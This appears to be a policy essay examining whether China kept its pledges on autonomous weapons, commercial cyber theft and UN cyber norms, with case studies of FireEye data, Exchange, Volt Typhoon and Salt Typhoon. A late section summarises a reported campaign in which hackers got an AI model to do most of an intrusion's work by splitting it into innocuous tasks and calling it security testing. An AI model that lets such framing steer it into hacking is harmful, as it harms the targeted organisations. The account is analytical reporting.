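The Strategist's *China military watch* doubted whether Chinese planners considered the laws of armed conflict in the way Western forces do. Chinese specialists have at least asked, in the arms control association's 2019 paper, whether the rules on sparing civilians would apply to AI weapons and who would be responsible for violations. It was odd to treat the first question as open, since nobody can review a weapon's legality without knowing whether those rules apply. The Chinese government's 2022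 paper effectively answered it by requiring "acceptable" autonomous weapons to comply with humanitarian law.

In 2016, China objected to relying on national reviews because their results don't bind other countries. The same objection applies to China's reviews as long as there is no treaty and the results stay secret.

### Broken promises and false impressions

No public evidence shows that any of these systems breaks a Chinese promise. When China proposed a treaty in 2018, it did not promise to give up the weapons in the meantime, and the treaty would not have covered any of the systems above as their makers describe them. Its 2021 statement against development supported an agreement between states and did not commit China to renouncing the weapons alone. The self-restraint in research that China requested in 2022 is too vague to test.

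The closest thing to a conflict involves the 2025 white paper, which said that "all relevant weapons systems" must remain under human control, a requirement that did not depend on a future treaty. A few months later, engineers at a state-owned company boasted on state television about drones that need no human controls. Beijing could reply that the manufacturer was exaggerating, that the commander who assigns the mission is in control, or that these drones are not "relevant". Each reply is possible, but either of the last two would leave the requirement with very little meaning.

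China is pursuing weapons that fight without people, though someone who saw only its name on campaigners' list of countries calling for a ban would probably assume that it was holding back. The air force that ran the 2018 contest was still offering reassurance on 6 December 2026, when it told a seminar with representatives from over 30 countries that it wanted the "peaceful development" of unmanned intelligent technologies, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026). It is hard to name a weapon that this statement, like the earlier ones, would rule out.

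CETC's swarm is harder to reconcile with China's 2022 paper than with the ban China has proposed. The paper says that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, which they could not do with a swarm that keeps attacking without a signal. If the PLA fields such a swarm, Chinese diplomats will have to explain why their army uses a weapon that does not meet their own standard for acceptable weapons.

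## Whether the 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft changed behaviour

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would have required the PLA to give up almost nothing. Xi's promise to Obama on 25 September 2015, by contrast, covered commercial cyber theft, which Chinese hackers were carrying out on a large scale to the benefit of Chinese companies. The promise was also fairly precise, and the victims had some chance of noticing whether the thefts stopped.

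### What the two presidents promised

The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) records a promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The promise counts trade secrets and other confidential business data as intellectual property. The pledge covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same English wording, so the two governments at least published the same promise.

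The pledge's condition about intent excludes spying for the state, even when the victim is a company. China keeps the pledge if its government hackers copy a fighter's plans from an aircraft maker so that the PLA can learn how to shoot the plane down, but breaks it if they copy an airliner's plans and pass them to a Chinese competitor.

The promise also covers only what governments knowingly do. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. At their joint appearance, Obama accepted this but said he hoped Xi would show that the state was not sponsoring the thefts (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) suggests that the word "knowingly" may have encouraged Chinese agencies to make their operations easier to deny.

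The line between commerce and security is harder to draw in China than the pledge implies. Williams notes in *The ‘China, Inc.+’ Challenge to Cyberspace Norms* that a law China passed less than three months before the summit counts "sustainable economic and social development" as part of national security. An official who believed that helping a Chinese chipmaker protected the nation might not see his intent as commercial. Williams adds that the line was under pressure in the United States too, where President Trump declared in 2017 that economic security is national security.

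In a second, broader passage on the Chinese list, both countries affirmed that states should not misappropriate intellectual property to help their companies, by hacking or by any other means. That would cover bribing an employee to steal files. However, the passage describes how states in general should behave, while the sentence on hacking describes what the two governments will do.

The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks twice a year. The talks would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases, but the agreement included no inspection rights. Obama said the question was now "are words followed by actions?" and kept open the option of sanctions.

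He also said that the United States did not hack for commercial gain, so by its own account it was giving up nothing. Some of its close allies do, Segal notes, so China was never the only country that failed to follow the rule.

China made similar promises within weeks. In October 2015 it agreed with the UK "not to conduct or support" such theft. British spokespeople would not say whether the statement was legally binding, according to The Register's *UK/China cyber security deal* (2015). In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, affirmed that "no country should conduct or support" such theft, according to CSIS's *G20 Communiqué Agrees on Language to Not Conduct Cyber Economic Espionage*. Both statements omit the word "knowingly". The UK and China repeated their promise in June 2016, in the UK government's *China-UK High Level Security Dialogue*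 (2016).

Germany's case, often listed with these, began only as an agreement to negotiate. Chancellor Angela Merkel said in Beijing on 29 October that she wanted a deal "very quickly" and that China had agreed, Carrier Management (2015) reported. The German ambassador hoped for a signature in the first half of 2016, according to the South China Morning Post's *Handshake to end the hacking*. Whether the two countries signed by then is unconfirmed. China made similar promises to Canada and, in April 2017, to Australia.

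### The pressure before the summit

American officials had known about the hacking for years but rarely confronted China in public. Segal explains that they did not want to reveal how they traced hackers, and that they needed Beijing's help with the economy, Iran and North Korea.

In February 2013, the security company Mandiant blamed attacks on 115 American companies on a PLA hacking unit, Unit 61398. A Chinese spokesman called the accusation "irresponsible and unprofessional". Obama raised the thefts with Xi that June, but Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had just begun to reveal the extent of America's own spying, which made it harder for the American government to complain.

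In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five PLA officers with stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. They had never before charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. A trial was unlikely, but Beijing took the case seriously enough to cancel a military dialogue on cyber issues.

In April 2015, Obama increased the pressure with an executive order that allowed the government to freeze the property of people and companies that profited from cyber theft. By that summer, newspapers were reporting that his administration was ready to use it against Chinese state-owned companies and senior Chinese officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* records that on 16 September, nine days before the pledge, Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop". Sanctions would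 have overshadowed Xi's first state visit to Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the head of domestic security, to negotiate, and the talks produced the pledge.

### What FireEye counted

The best-known attempt to measure the pledge's effect is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, an American security company that had acquired Mandiant. It covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye counted each successful remote entry into a victim's network, using evidence from Mandiant's investigations, the client networks it monitored and its detection products. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 of these intrusions, 182 of them on American networks and the rest in 25 other countries.

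According to Segal, FireEye's monthly chart falls from about 60 active intrusions in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. These cannot all be new break-ins, because the count did not fall much until mid-2014, and five months at 60 would already exceed the total of 262. FireEye must have counted each intrusion in every month that it was under way. The decline could therefore mean that hackers broke in less often or that victims removed them sooner.

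The chart makes it hard to credit the pledge with the decline. Intrusions had been falling for about fifteen months when Xi and Obama announced the pledge, and FireEye's data continue for only eight months after it. Intrusions also dropped further just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. FireEye did not print monthly figures, so readers can only estimate from the graph how much of the fall came before the pledge. But FireEye itself concluded that the pledge was one event among changes that had been going on for years.

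Press coverage made the pledge look more effective than this. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story, reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise and that breaches had fallen by 90% in two years. That two-year period began more than a year before the pledge.

FireEye's count is also limited to what the company could see, mostly among its own customers. It includes every kind of target, so a break-in at a ministry counts as much as one at a carmaker, although only the second could break the pledge. But FireEye sells protection against Chinese hackers and has little commercial reason to report a drop in their break-ins, which makes the overall finding more believable.

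The hacking continued after the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One of them had been attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States since mid-2014 and had not changed its tools.

These intrusions are weaker evidence of a broken pledge than they first appear. FireEye describes ten incidents or clusters of incidents at companies during or after the month of the pledge. The hackers installed back doors, stole passwords and in a few cases gathered files as if to copy them. FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets leave a company's network after the pledge in any of the ten. The defenders may have caught the intruders in time, in which case the intrusions could still have been attempts at commercial theft. But some of the files concerned navigation technology, which has both military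 and commercial uses, and FireEye acknowledged that it could not tell which purpose the spying served without knowing who would use the data.

### Why the intrusions fell

The decline began within weeks of the charges against the five officers, and the later drop came while Washington was openly preparing sanctions. If Chinese leaders cared about the consequences of being caught, they would have restrained their hackers at roughly this time.

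Xi was also reorganising the hackers for his own reasons. He took charge of a new leading group on internet security in February 2014, and the PLA opened a cyber intelligence research centre that June. These dates are too close to the indictment for timing alone to separate the two explanations. The largest change came on 31 December 2015, when a new branch, the Strategic Support Force, brought the PLA's cyber units together. It may have kept the numbers low in 2016, but it cannot have started a decline that was already a year and a half old, unless units had cut back in preparation.

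Xi's anti-corruption campaign may also have contributed. If some PLA hackers were selling stolen designs on the side, as Maurer suspected, a crackdown on private use of state resources would have reduced commercial theft even if Washington had never complained. There is little direct evidence for this. Maurer suggested watching for corruption cases against senior PLA commanders involved in hacking, which would at least have shown that Xi was trying to bring the units under control.

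FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change in how the groups worked. Some replaced tools that researchers had exposed, others carried on as before, and one stopped breaking into American organisations and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan. This does not look like the result of one order that everybody obeyed, though an order that reached the military units and missed the contractors could still explain it.

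Other companies saw hackers changing targets too. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, noticed a flurry of new spying that began in late 2015 against Russian government agencies and technology firms, and against targets in India, Japan and South Korea. According to NDTV, one group involved seemed to have ended a series of attacks on the American energy sector. That suggests Beijing, or the hackers themselves, wanted to avoid trouble with Washington in particular. But the decline FireEye recorded extended to other countries, so a change of targets explains only part of it.

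The least flattering explanation is that the hackers became harder to detect. In *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai describe how China moved much of this work from the "relatively noisy" PLA to more skilled people in the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. The PLA could then concentrate on preparing for war, and the United States would catch fewer Chinese spies. On this account, China had already planned the change, and Xi could present it as a concession. Segal also argued, in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the number of attacks was the wrong measure, since a few well-chosen thefts can do more economic damage than many careless ones.

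If hiding alone explained the fall, investigators should later have discovered many thefts from 2015 and 2016 that nobody noticed at the time. They found some, but too few to account for a fall of this size. They may have missed the rest. But Williams wrote in 2018 that both private analysts and American officials saw a lower volume of theft than before, and the officials had their own sources in addition to what companies detected.

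The pledge itself probably played a modest role. CrowdStrike, another American security company, saw no change by mid-October 2015, three weeks after the pledge, though a large bureaucracy may need longer than that to change course. Most likely, the threat of punishment and Xi's own reforms reduced the number of intrusions, and the pledge helped keep it down for a while by giving Beijing a clear limit and a reason to respect it. The evidence is not good enough to say how much each contributed.

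### The return of commercial theft

By 2018 American officials said the improvement had ended. William Evanina, who ran the government's counterintelligence centre, told reporters in July that the agreement had produced a "lull" in the thefts but had not stopped them, according to Defense One (2018). In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement.

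The US Trade Representative had reached a similar conclusion in March 2018, after investigating China's technology policies, and gave old and new examples in a November update. The investigation provided the legal basis for tariffs, so the officials who wrote it up were hardly neutral. Trump and his advisers also tended to describe every Chinese acquisition of technology as theft, including deals in which American companies handed over know-how in exchange for access to the Chinese market. The hacking pledge did not cover such deals, although China promised at the same summit not to make technology transfer a general condition of doing business.

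Outside the government, the case that China had broken the pledge looked weaker for some time. In April 2018, CNAS still found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement as written.

Showing that China broke the pledge requires evidence that hackers stole business secrets after September 2015, that the Chinese government carried out or knowingly supported the theft, and that the purpose was to help companies compete. Most of the famous cases fall short on at least one of these points. An indictment is also an accusation still untested in court, and its date can mislead. In 2019, prosecutors brought charges over the theft of 80 million patient records from the health insurer Anthem, but the break-in took place in 2014.

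| Case | What the hackers took or sought | Alleged link to the Chinese state | Evidence of commercial theft after the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyusec, charged in 2017 | Business secrets of Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble | Outside analysts tie the firm to the Ministry of State Security | Strong on the theft, weaker on the state's role |
| APT10, charged in 2018 | Intellectual property, through companies that run other firms' computer systems | Prosecutors say they worked with the ministry's Tianjin bureau | Fairly strong, though who benefited is mostly inferred |
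| Anthem, charged in 2019 | Patient records | Not firmly established | None, since the break-in came earlier and fits ordinary spying |
| Two hackers, charged in July 2020 | Intellectual property, including COVID-19 research | Prosecutors tie them to the ministry | Mixed, because a government also wants vaccines for its own people |
| Microsoft Exchange, blamed on China in 2021 | Access to email servers, at first those of think tanks and similar targets | The United States blames the ministry | Weak, since it looks mainly like political spying |

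The Boyusec case is the clearest example of commercial theft. Prosecutors charged three men who worked for Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with stealing files from Trimble between December 2015 and March 2016. The first alleged theft came within about three months of the pledge. Trimble makes satellite navigation technology, a category FireEye had found ambiguous, but prosecutors specified that the stolen design "had no military applications". They did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft. Williams concludes that Beijing was either violating the agreement or exploiting its ambiguities. Boyusec's staff may instead have been working for themselves in this case and for the state in others.

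The charges against APT10, a hacking group also known as Cloud Hopper, link the hacking more firmly to the state. The group broke into companies such as Hewlett Packard and IBM that manage computer systems for other businesses, which gave it access to their customers' networks. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two of its members, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. Thirteen other countries joined the accusation or expressed concern, and the European Union later imposed travel restrictions on Zhang. This allied support makes it less likely that Washington invented the case to help its trade war, although the allies may have relied partly on American intelligence.

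APT10's reason for wanting the information is less certain. FireEye thought the group both collected military intelligence and stole business data to support Chinese companies. If that is right, only some of its work broke the pledge. An outsider would have to trace the stolen files to a Chinese company to be sure that a particular theft did.

In July 2021 the American government also charged four people whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security over a hacking campaign that lasted from 2011 to 2018. The campaign continued through the supposed lull, which supports the view that some hackers never stopped. On the same day, the United States denounced the Microsoft Exchange operation. The European Union described that operation's purpose as "intellectual property theft and espionage", but Segal thought it looked like political espionage.

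China denies any commercial cyber theft. The Register (2015) quotes Premier Li Keqiang as saying "We are against cyber theft and the stealing of trade secrets", and Xi said much the same beside Obama. When the United States names Chinese hackers, officials in Beijing often call the accusation unprofessional or unscientific. They were already saying this in 2013, when the evidence against Unit 61398 was strong, so we can learn little from the denials since then. Beijing also cannot take credit for the decline without contradicting its denials of earlier theft.

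More recent assessments describe a problem broader than hacking. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, also covers theft by employees and technology transfers disguised as collaboration. Theft by employees falls outside the main 2015 commitment because it need not involve breaking into a computer, but it plainly goes against the broader passage in the Chinese list.

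### How long the pledge held

Segal and Laskai call the period after the summit a three-year hiatus, which is generous. The Trimble theft began almost immediately, and in April 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security warned that APT10 was becoming more active against companies around the world. It is fairer to say that Chinese commercial hacking stayed well below its earlier level for about two years, with serious exceptions throughout, and that by late 2018 there was good reason to think China was breaking its promise.

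Segal and Laskai suggest the trade war as one possible reason the theft returned. The Trump administration was restricting Chinese investment, blocking Chinese telecommunications companies and raising tariffs, so Beijing may have seen little point in keeping an agreement with a country that was already punishing it. This probably explains some of what happened in 2018, but the warning about APT10 came about a year before the first tariffs. China also reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017, when APT10's activity was already public. At least some of the theft therefore resumed, or continued, while relations were still tolerable.

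The restraint did not last once the pressure eased, which in Johnston's terms suggests adapting more than learning. In 2018 Segal and Laskai wrote that Chinese leaders had "embraced the distinction" between commercial and ordinary spying, but by 2022 Segal thought that Chinese officials had never seemed to accept it.

The pledge had the most effect when Washington had a specific penalty ready and was willing to withhold it if China complied. The timing also suited Beijing, because Xi wanted a successful visit and was already tightening control over the PLA's hackers. American companies and agencies could detect many of the thefts, at least those by the PLA's less skilled units. All of these conditions had weakened by 2018. The visit was long over, more skilled hackers had taken over some of the work, and the United States was penalising China for many things at once, so keeping this pledge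 would no longer have spared it much.

The 2015 agreement set up ministerial talks that could review whether China had answered letters about hacking cases on time, but it gave them no way to check whether stolen designs had reached Chinese factories.

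## China's hacking and the UN cyber norms it endorsed

In June 2015, three months before Xi made his promise to Obama, experts from twenty countries, including China, agreed at the UN on eleven cyber norms. The norms are wider in scope than Xi's promise but do not mention trade secrets. They deal mostly with damage caused by hacking, what governments tolerate on their own territory, and how governments handle software flaws.

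### What the norms ask of a government

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015) contains the original wording of the norms. The *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), by another UN group that also included a Chinese expert, explains each norm.

The best-known norm asks states not to conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure". But the norm covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". Read literally, it prohibits only cyber activity that the law already forbids, so a government that considers its operation lawful can believe it has also kept the norm. The summary at the front of the 2015 report omits this condition, which makes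 the norm sound stricter than it is. Each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. The experts' 2021 report gives examples that include energy, water, health care, telecommunications and elections.

Under another norm, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit "internationally wrongful acts" by means of ICTs. A government that discovers such an act, or is warned of one in good faith, should take reasonable steps to end it. It does not have to monitor all traffic on its networks, and a warning is not proof that it was responsible. The experts added that states must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts, so hiring a private company does not excuse a government.

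Under the norm on software flaws, states should "encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities" and share the remedies. Responsible reporting usually means telling the software's maker privately and making the details public only after the maker has written a fix. The norm does not require a government to report flaws that its own spies have found.

None of the eleven norms mentions espionage. International law has no general rule against spying in peacetime, which nearly every government does, and in 2021 all UN members repeated that the norms are not meant to prohibit what the law allows. The American position, as Segal describes it, is that spying for national security is "fair game". To show that a spying operation broke a norm, an accuser therefore has to find something else wrong with it. The accuser could cite the norm on human rights, under which states should respect UN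 resolutions on privacy. When the experts of 2021 discussed that norm, they warned about "arbitrary or unlawful mass surveillance". Of the eleven, it comes closest to limiting espionage, and it is awkward for the United States as well as for China.

China takes a stricter view of international law on hacking than the United States does. According to Segal, Beijing tends to treat sovereignty as a rule that even a minor intrusion into another country's networks would violate, while the United States thinks that some operations with little or no effect may be lawful. Most of the operations China is accused of would therefore be illegal under its own view. China has never had to reconcile that view with those operations, because it denies carrying them out.

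### What China wanted instead

The infrastructure norm was largely an American idea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* describes it as one of the norms Washington had been promoting, and Segal counts four American proposals that China and Russia accepted. But the two countries, along with Pakistan, Malaysia and Belarus, opposed a reference to the article of the UN Charter on self-defence against armed attack. They were also unhappy that the United States had begun to name state hackers in public, and the final report included a sentence that accusations "should be substantiated". China has since found that sentence useful, although it is a reasonable requirement for any accuser.

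China had proposed rules of its own in September 2011, when it sent the UN a draft code of conduct together with Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The code would have committed states not to use networks for "hostile activities or acts of aggression" or spread "information weapons", and to cooperate against online material that encouraged secession or undermined a country's stability. Western governments saw this cooperation as an excuse for censorship. China, Russia and four Central Asian states submitted a revised code in January 2015, but the UN expert group that agreed on the eleven norms that year only noted it.

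In September 2020 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced a Global Initiative on Data Security, partly in reply to the Trump administration, which a month earlier had expanded a campaign to keep Chinese companies out of American telecommunications and cloud services. Through the initiative, China asked companies not to build back doors into their products and states not to demand data stored in other countries without permission. It also opposed mass surveillance of other states and the theft of important data from their critical infrastructure. The initiative therefore went further in opposing spying than the UN norms did. It was not binding and contained no way to check whether anyone, including China, complied.

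China has also kept asking for new binding rules. In February 2022 it joined Russia in calling for a "universal international legal instrument" on states' use of these technologies. But Segal writes that China has resisted detailed discussion of how existing law, especially the law of armed conflict, applies to hacking. Chinese diplomats argue that such discussion would turn cyberspace into a battlefield. They have a point, since rules about how to fight can make fighting seem normal, but armies prepare for cyber warfare whether or not diplomats discuss it. A new treaty would also take many years, and in the meantime China would avoid saying which operations it considers unlawful in war.

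On 10 July 2025, as the second open-ended working group was ending, its chair wrote to delegations that the final text was a "best attempt" at a balance that could win consensus (United Nations, 2025). China joined that consensus, and in July 2026 it submitted *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) at the first plenary of the new Global Mechanism.

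China wrote in the paper, "No country shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means." This is firmer than the 2015 norm because it does not depend on what international law already forbids. However, a hacker who gains access to a power station without changing anything has not sabotaged it. The paper's list of sectors includes energy, transport, water, finance and the defence industry, but not telecommunications. The list gives only examples, so the omission may mean nothing.

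The position paper does not mention the eleven norms. It calls for international rules that "keep pace with the times", but not explicitly for a treaty, and devotes much of its space to AI, trade and data. The announcement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), presented the main novelty as a principle of "digital sovereignty", which builds on the older idea of cyber sovereignty. In the paper, it means that each country may choose its own technology and suppliers and that nobody should force it to take sides. That would suit China, whose companies Washington is trying to exclude from foreign markets, and many developing countries that want to buy from both China and the United States.

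UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that some delegations at the July plenary complained about states that use proxies so they can deny an operation. Australia and Egypt lead the Mechanism's specialised group on new threats to critical infrastructure, which would be a suitable place to ask China whether its proposed rule against sabotage also forbids preparing for sabotage.

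### The Microsoft Exchange intrusions of 2021

In early 2021 hackers used flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed in Exchange, its email server software, to read the mail of think tanks and similar targets. Segal writes that when they learned a fix was coming, they scanned almost the entire internet for vulnerable servers. The hackers broke into tens of thousands of organisations, few of which are likely to have interested Chinese intelligence. They left many servers with backdoors that other criminals could use.

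In March 2021 Microsoft blamed a Chinese state group for the hacking of Exchange email servers. On 19 July the American government attributed the operation to China's Ministry of State Security "with a high degree of confidence". *What Makes This Attribution of Chinese Hacking Different* (Lonergan, 2021) compares the American statement with those that the European Union, NATO, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued the same week. No larger group of countries had coordinated such an accusation before, and NATO had never publicly condemned Chinese hacking. But the accusations differed, and the EU said only that the activity came from Chinese territory.

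The public evidence for the ministry's role was thin at first. American agencies published a guide to more than fifty techniques used by Chinese hackers, which helped defenders but did not prove who had ordered this operation. The indictment released the same day concerned a different campaign. In July 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men over the Exchange intrusions and alleged that officers of the ministry's Shanghai bureau had directed the hacking. The charges are more specific than anything published in 2021, but they are still accusations.

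The EU cited the UN norms in its statement and the White House did not, which Lonergan considers a lost opportunity. The omission may also reflect how poorly the norms fit. The norm on infrastructure concerns intentional damage or impairment, so reading other people's email does not breach it. Some victims had to disconnect their servers to clean them, but the hackers seem to have wanted information.

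The norm on territory fits better, because an accuser has to prove only that China knew about the hacking and let it continue, not that government employees did it. The accuser would still have to name an internationally wrongful act, and the EU did not explain which rule of international law the intrusions had broken. The most serious complaint is that the hackers recklessly exposed thousands of bystanders to other criminals to reach a few targets, and none of the eleven norms deals directly with that.

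### Volt Typhoon and access to infrastructure

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that has been breaking into American infrastructure since mid-2021. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) lists victims on Guam and the US mainland, including communications companies, utilities, transport and maritime organisations, and government bodies. Guam is important because American forces would use their bases there in a war over Taiwan.

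Microsoft and the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exposed the group on 24 May 2023. Microsoft had "medium confidence" that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. By February 2024 American agencies were more confident, and reported that the hackers had kept their access to some victims for at least five years and that neither their targets nor their behaviour resembled ordinary spying. A small water company has few secrets that would interest a foreign government. The inference that the hackers were preparing for an attack is fairly good, but nobody has published an order to do so.

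The FBI announced in January 2024 that it had removed the group's software from hundreds of hijacked routers, mostly in small offices and homes, but the campaign continued. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group got into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks through another set of hijacked devices, which it replaced rapidly. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes this operation as three years long and cites sources who said it had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. Two months earlier, American authorities had disrupted a Chinese-backed campaign that also relied on hijacked devices, according to *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). Whether it was the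 same network is unconfirmed.

There is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon has turned off anyone's power or water. On a literal reading, the group has therefore not damaged or impaired infrastructure, and China, if it is responsible, has not broken the norm.

Many people find that reading too generous. Someone who hides explosives under a bridge has not damaged it, but nobody would call that responsible behaviour, and a norm that applies only after the explosion gives little protection. But explosives have one use, whereas access to a network can be used to read files, cause a blackout or both, and the intruder can change purpose without leaving a trace. If the norm forbade access, it would forbid much ordinary spying, which is presumably one reason governments that spy did not write it that way.

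An accuser could also rely on the UN Charter, which prohibits threats of force as well as its use. Hidden access does not threaten a victim who is unaware of it. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had all but admitted the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, and had linked them to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took the remarks as a warning. If the report is accurate, it strengthens both the attribution to China and the claim that it was making a threat. However, the remarks were reportedly indirect, and Beijing publicly denies any connection with the group.

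Even using the access in a war would not always breach the norm. The law of armed conflict allows attacks on military objectives, which can include a port or a power line that serves a base, provided the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Shutting down a city's water would be much harder to justify. The norm is therefore most useful in peacetime, but the hackers have so far kept within its wording while preparing for the kind of attack it is meant to prevent.

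### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

Salt Typhoon's work looks much more like traditional espionage. By December 2024 American officials had counted nine telecommunications companies among its victims, according to Pakistan Today's *US adds 9th telcom to list of companies hacked*. The hackers took large quantities of metadata, which shows who contacted whom and when. They also targeted Donald Trump, JD Vance and people linked to Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. They reportedly reached the systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, which could have revealed which Chinese agents the FBI was watching.

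The campaign affected more than 200 organisations and over 80 countries, according to FBI figures from August 2025 reported by breached.company. Perkins Coie's *Salt Typhoon Cyberattacks* records that the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other American agencies published an advisory that month with agencies from twelve partner countries. The NSA (2025) listed telecommunications, government, transport, hotels and military networks among the targets. Hotel and travel records, combined with telephone data, can show where a person went and whom they met.

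This attribution is the best supported of the four. CISA (2025), the American cyber defence agency, based the advisory on investigations in several countries. The agencies also named three Chinese companies that they believed had supplied the Ministry of State Security and the PLA (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Britain has since sanctioned two Chinese firms in connection with the campaign, according to Telco Magazine's *UK Sanctions Salt Typhoon Hackers Tied to Telco Breaches* (2026). The reliance on contractors explains why Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) describes "links" to the ministry. A contractor may choose some targets itself, but it is hard to think of a private buyer for American politicians' call records.

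In August 2026, a congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and network connections in the United States after regulators had restricted them, and that one of these networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). The investigation was bipartisan (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). Carriers transport a great deal of traffic that they do not inspect, so a route through a company's network does not show that the company helped the hackers.

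The infrastructure norm hardly applies, even though the UN experts counted telecommunications as critical, because a spy who listens to telephone calls needs the telephones to work. The privacy norm fits better, because the hackers collected data on huge numbers of people who could have had no intelligence value. Pressing that argument would embarrass the United States, whose NSA collected telephone metadata in bulk for years. American governments have also long argued that the main human rights treaty on privacy does not protect foreigners outside American territory.

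The Salt Typhoon allegations conflict more clearly with China's own 2020 initiative than with the UN norms. The initiative opposed stealing important data from other countries' infrastructure and collecting foreigners' personal information on a large scale. If the thirteen countries are right about Salt Typhoon, China did what it had asked other countries not to do. The initiative was only a proposal, so China would not have broken an agreement by ignoring it, but doing so would make its other proposals for cyberspace less believable.

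One of the eleven norms is that governments should protect their own critical infrastructure, so the victims had responsibilities too. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the American government was warned in 2022 that weaknesses in the telephone networks had created a "perilous" situation. The damage was therefore partly avoidable, though that does not excuse the intruders.

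### The AI-assisted campaign that Anthropic reported

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and closed the hackers' accounts. The hackers succeeded in only a few cases.

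The hackers had divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and had described it to the model as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few important decisions. The model's results sometimes included passwords that did not work or public information labeled as secret, so the hackers had to check them.

Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It could see what the hackers had asked its model to do, which outside investigators rarely can. But it did not publicly explain how it had linked them to the Chinese state, and security researchers complained that it had not released the technical traces they needed to check its account. Anthropic also competes with Chinese AI companies and had barred Chinese-controlled firms from its services that September. These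 points don't show that the attribution is wrong, but the public has to rely on the company's word more than in the other three cases.

The norms apply to what a state does, whatever tools it uses, so spying on a ministry with a language model is no more forbidden than spying on it by hand. The campaign would have broken the 2015 pledge if the hackers wanted the chemical companies' trade secrets for Chinese competitors, but Anthropic did not establish that they did. The norm against spreading malicious tools does not fit well either, because the hackers relied mostly on widely available software.

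AI matters more for how many victims hackers can reach. According to UNIDIR's summary, delegates at the UN in July 2026 said AI speeds up the search for flaws and lets less skilled people carry out attacks. A norm that permits espionage was easier to tolerate when each operation took a team of experts several weeks. China's position paper that month proposed using AI as "a new shield for cybersecurity". If Anthropic's attribution is correct, a Chinese state group had already used AI for hacking ten months earlier.

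### China's rule on software flaws

Since 1 September 2021, companies that make or sell network products in China have had to report any security flaw they discover to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. They must also repair the flaw promptly. Researchers may not normally publish the details before a repair is available, and they may not give undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

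Part of this is good practice and fits the UN norm on responsible reporting, because it stops people from publicising a flaw before anyone can fix it. But the government learns about flaws while they are still unfixed, since 48 hours is usually too short to write a repair and get customers to install it. In 2023, researchers for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the industry ministry shares the reports with other bodies, including one that belongs to the Ministry of State Security, which runs many of China's hacking operations.

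China has enforced the rule, or at least its spirit. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that an enormous number of programs use, and told the volunteers who maintained it, as responsible reporting normally requires. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly informed the government.

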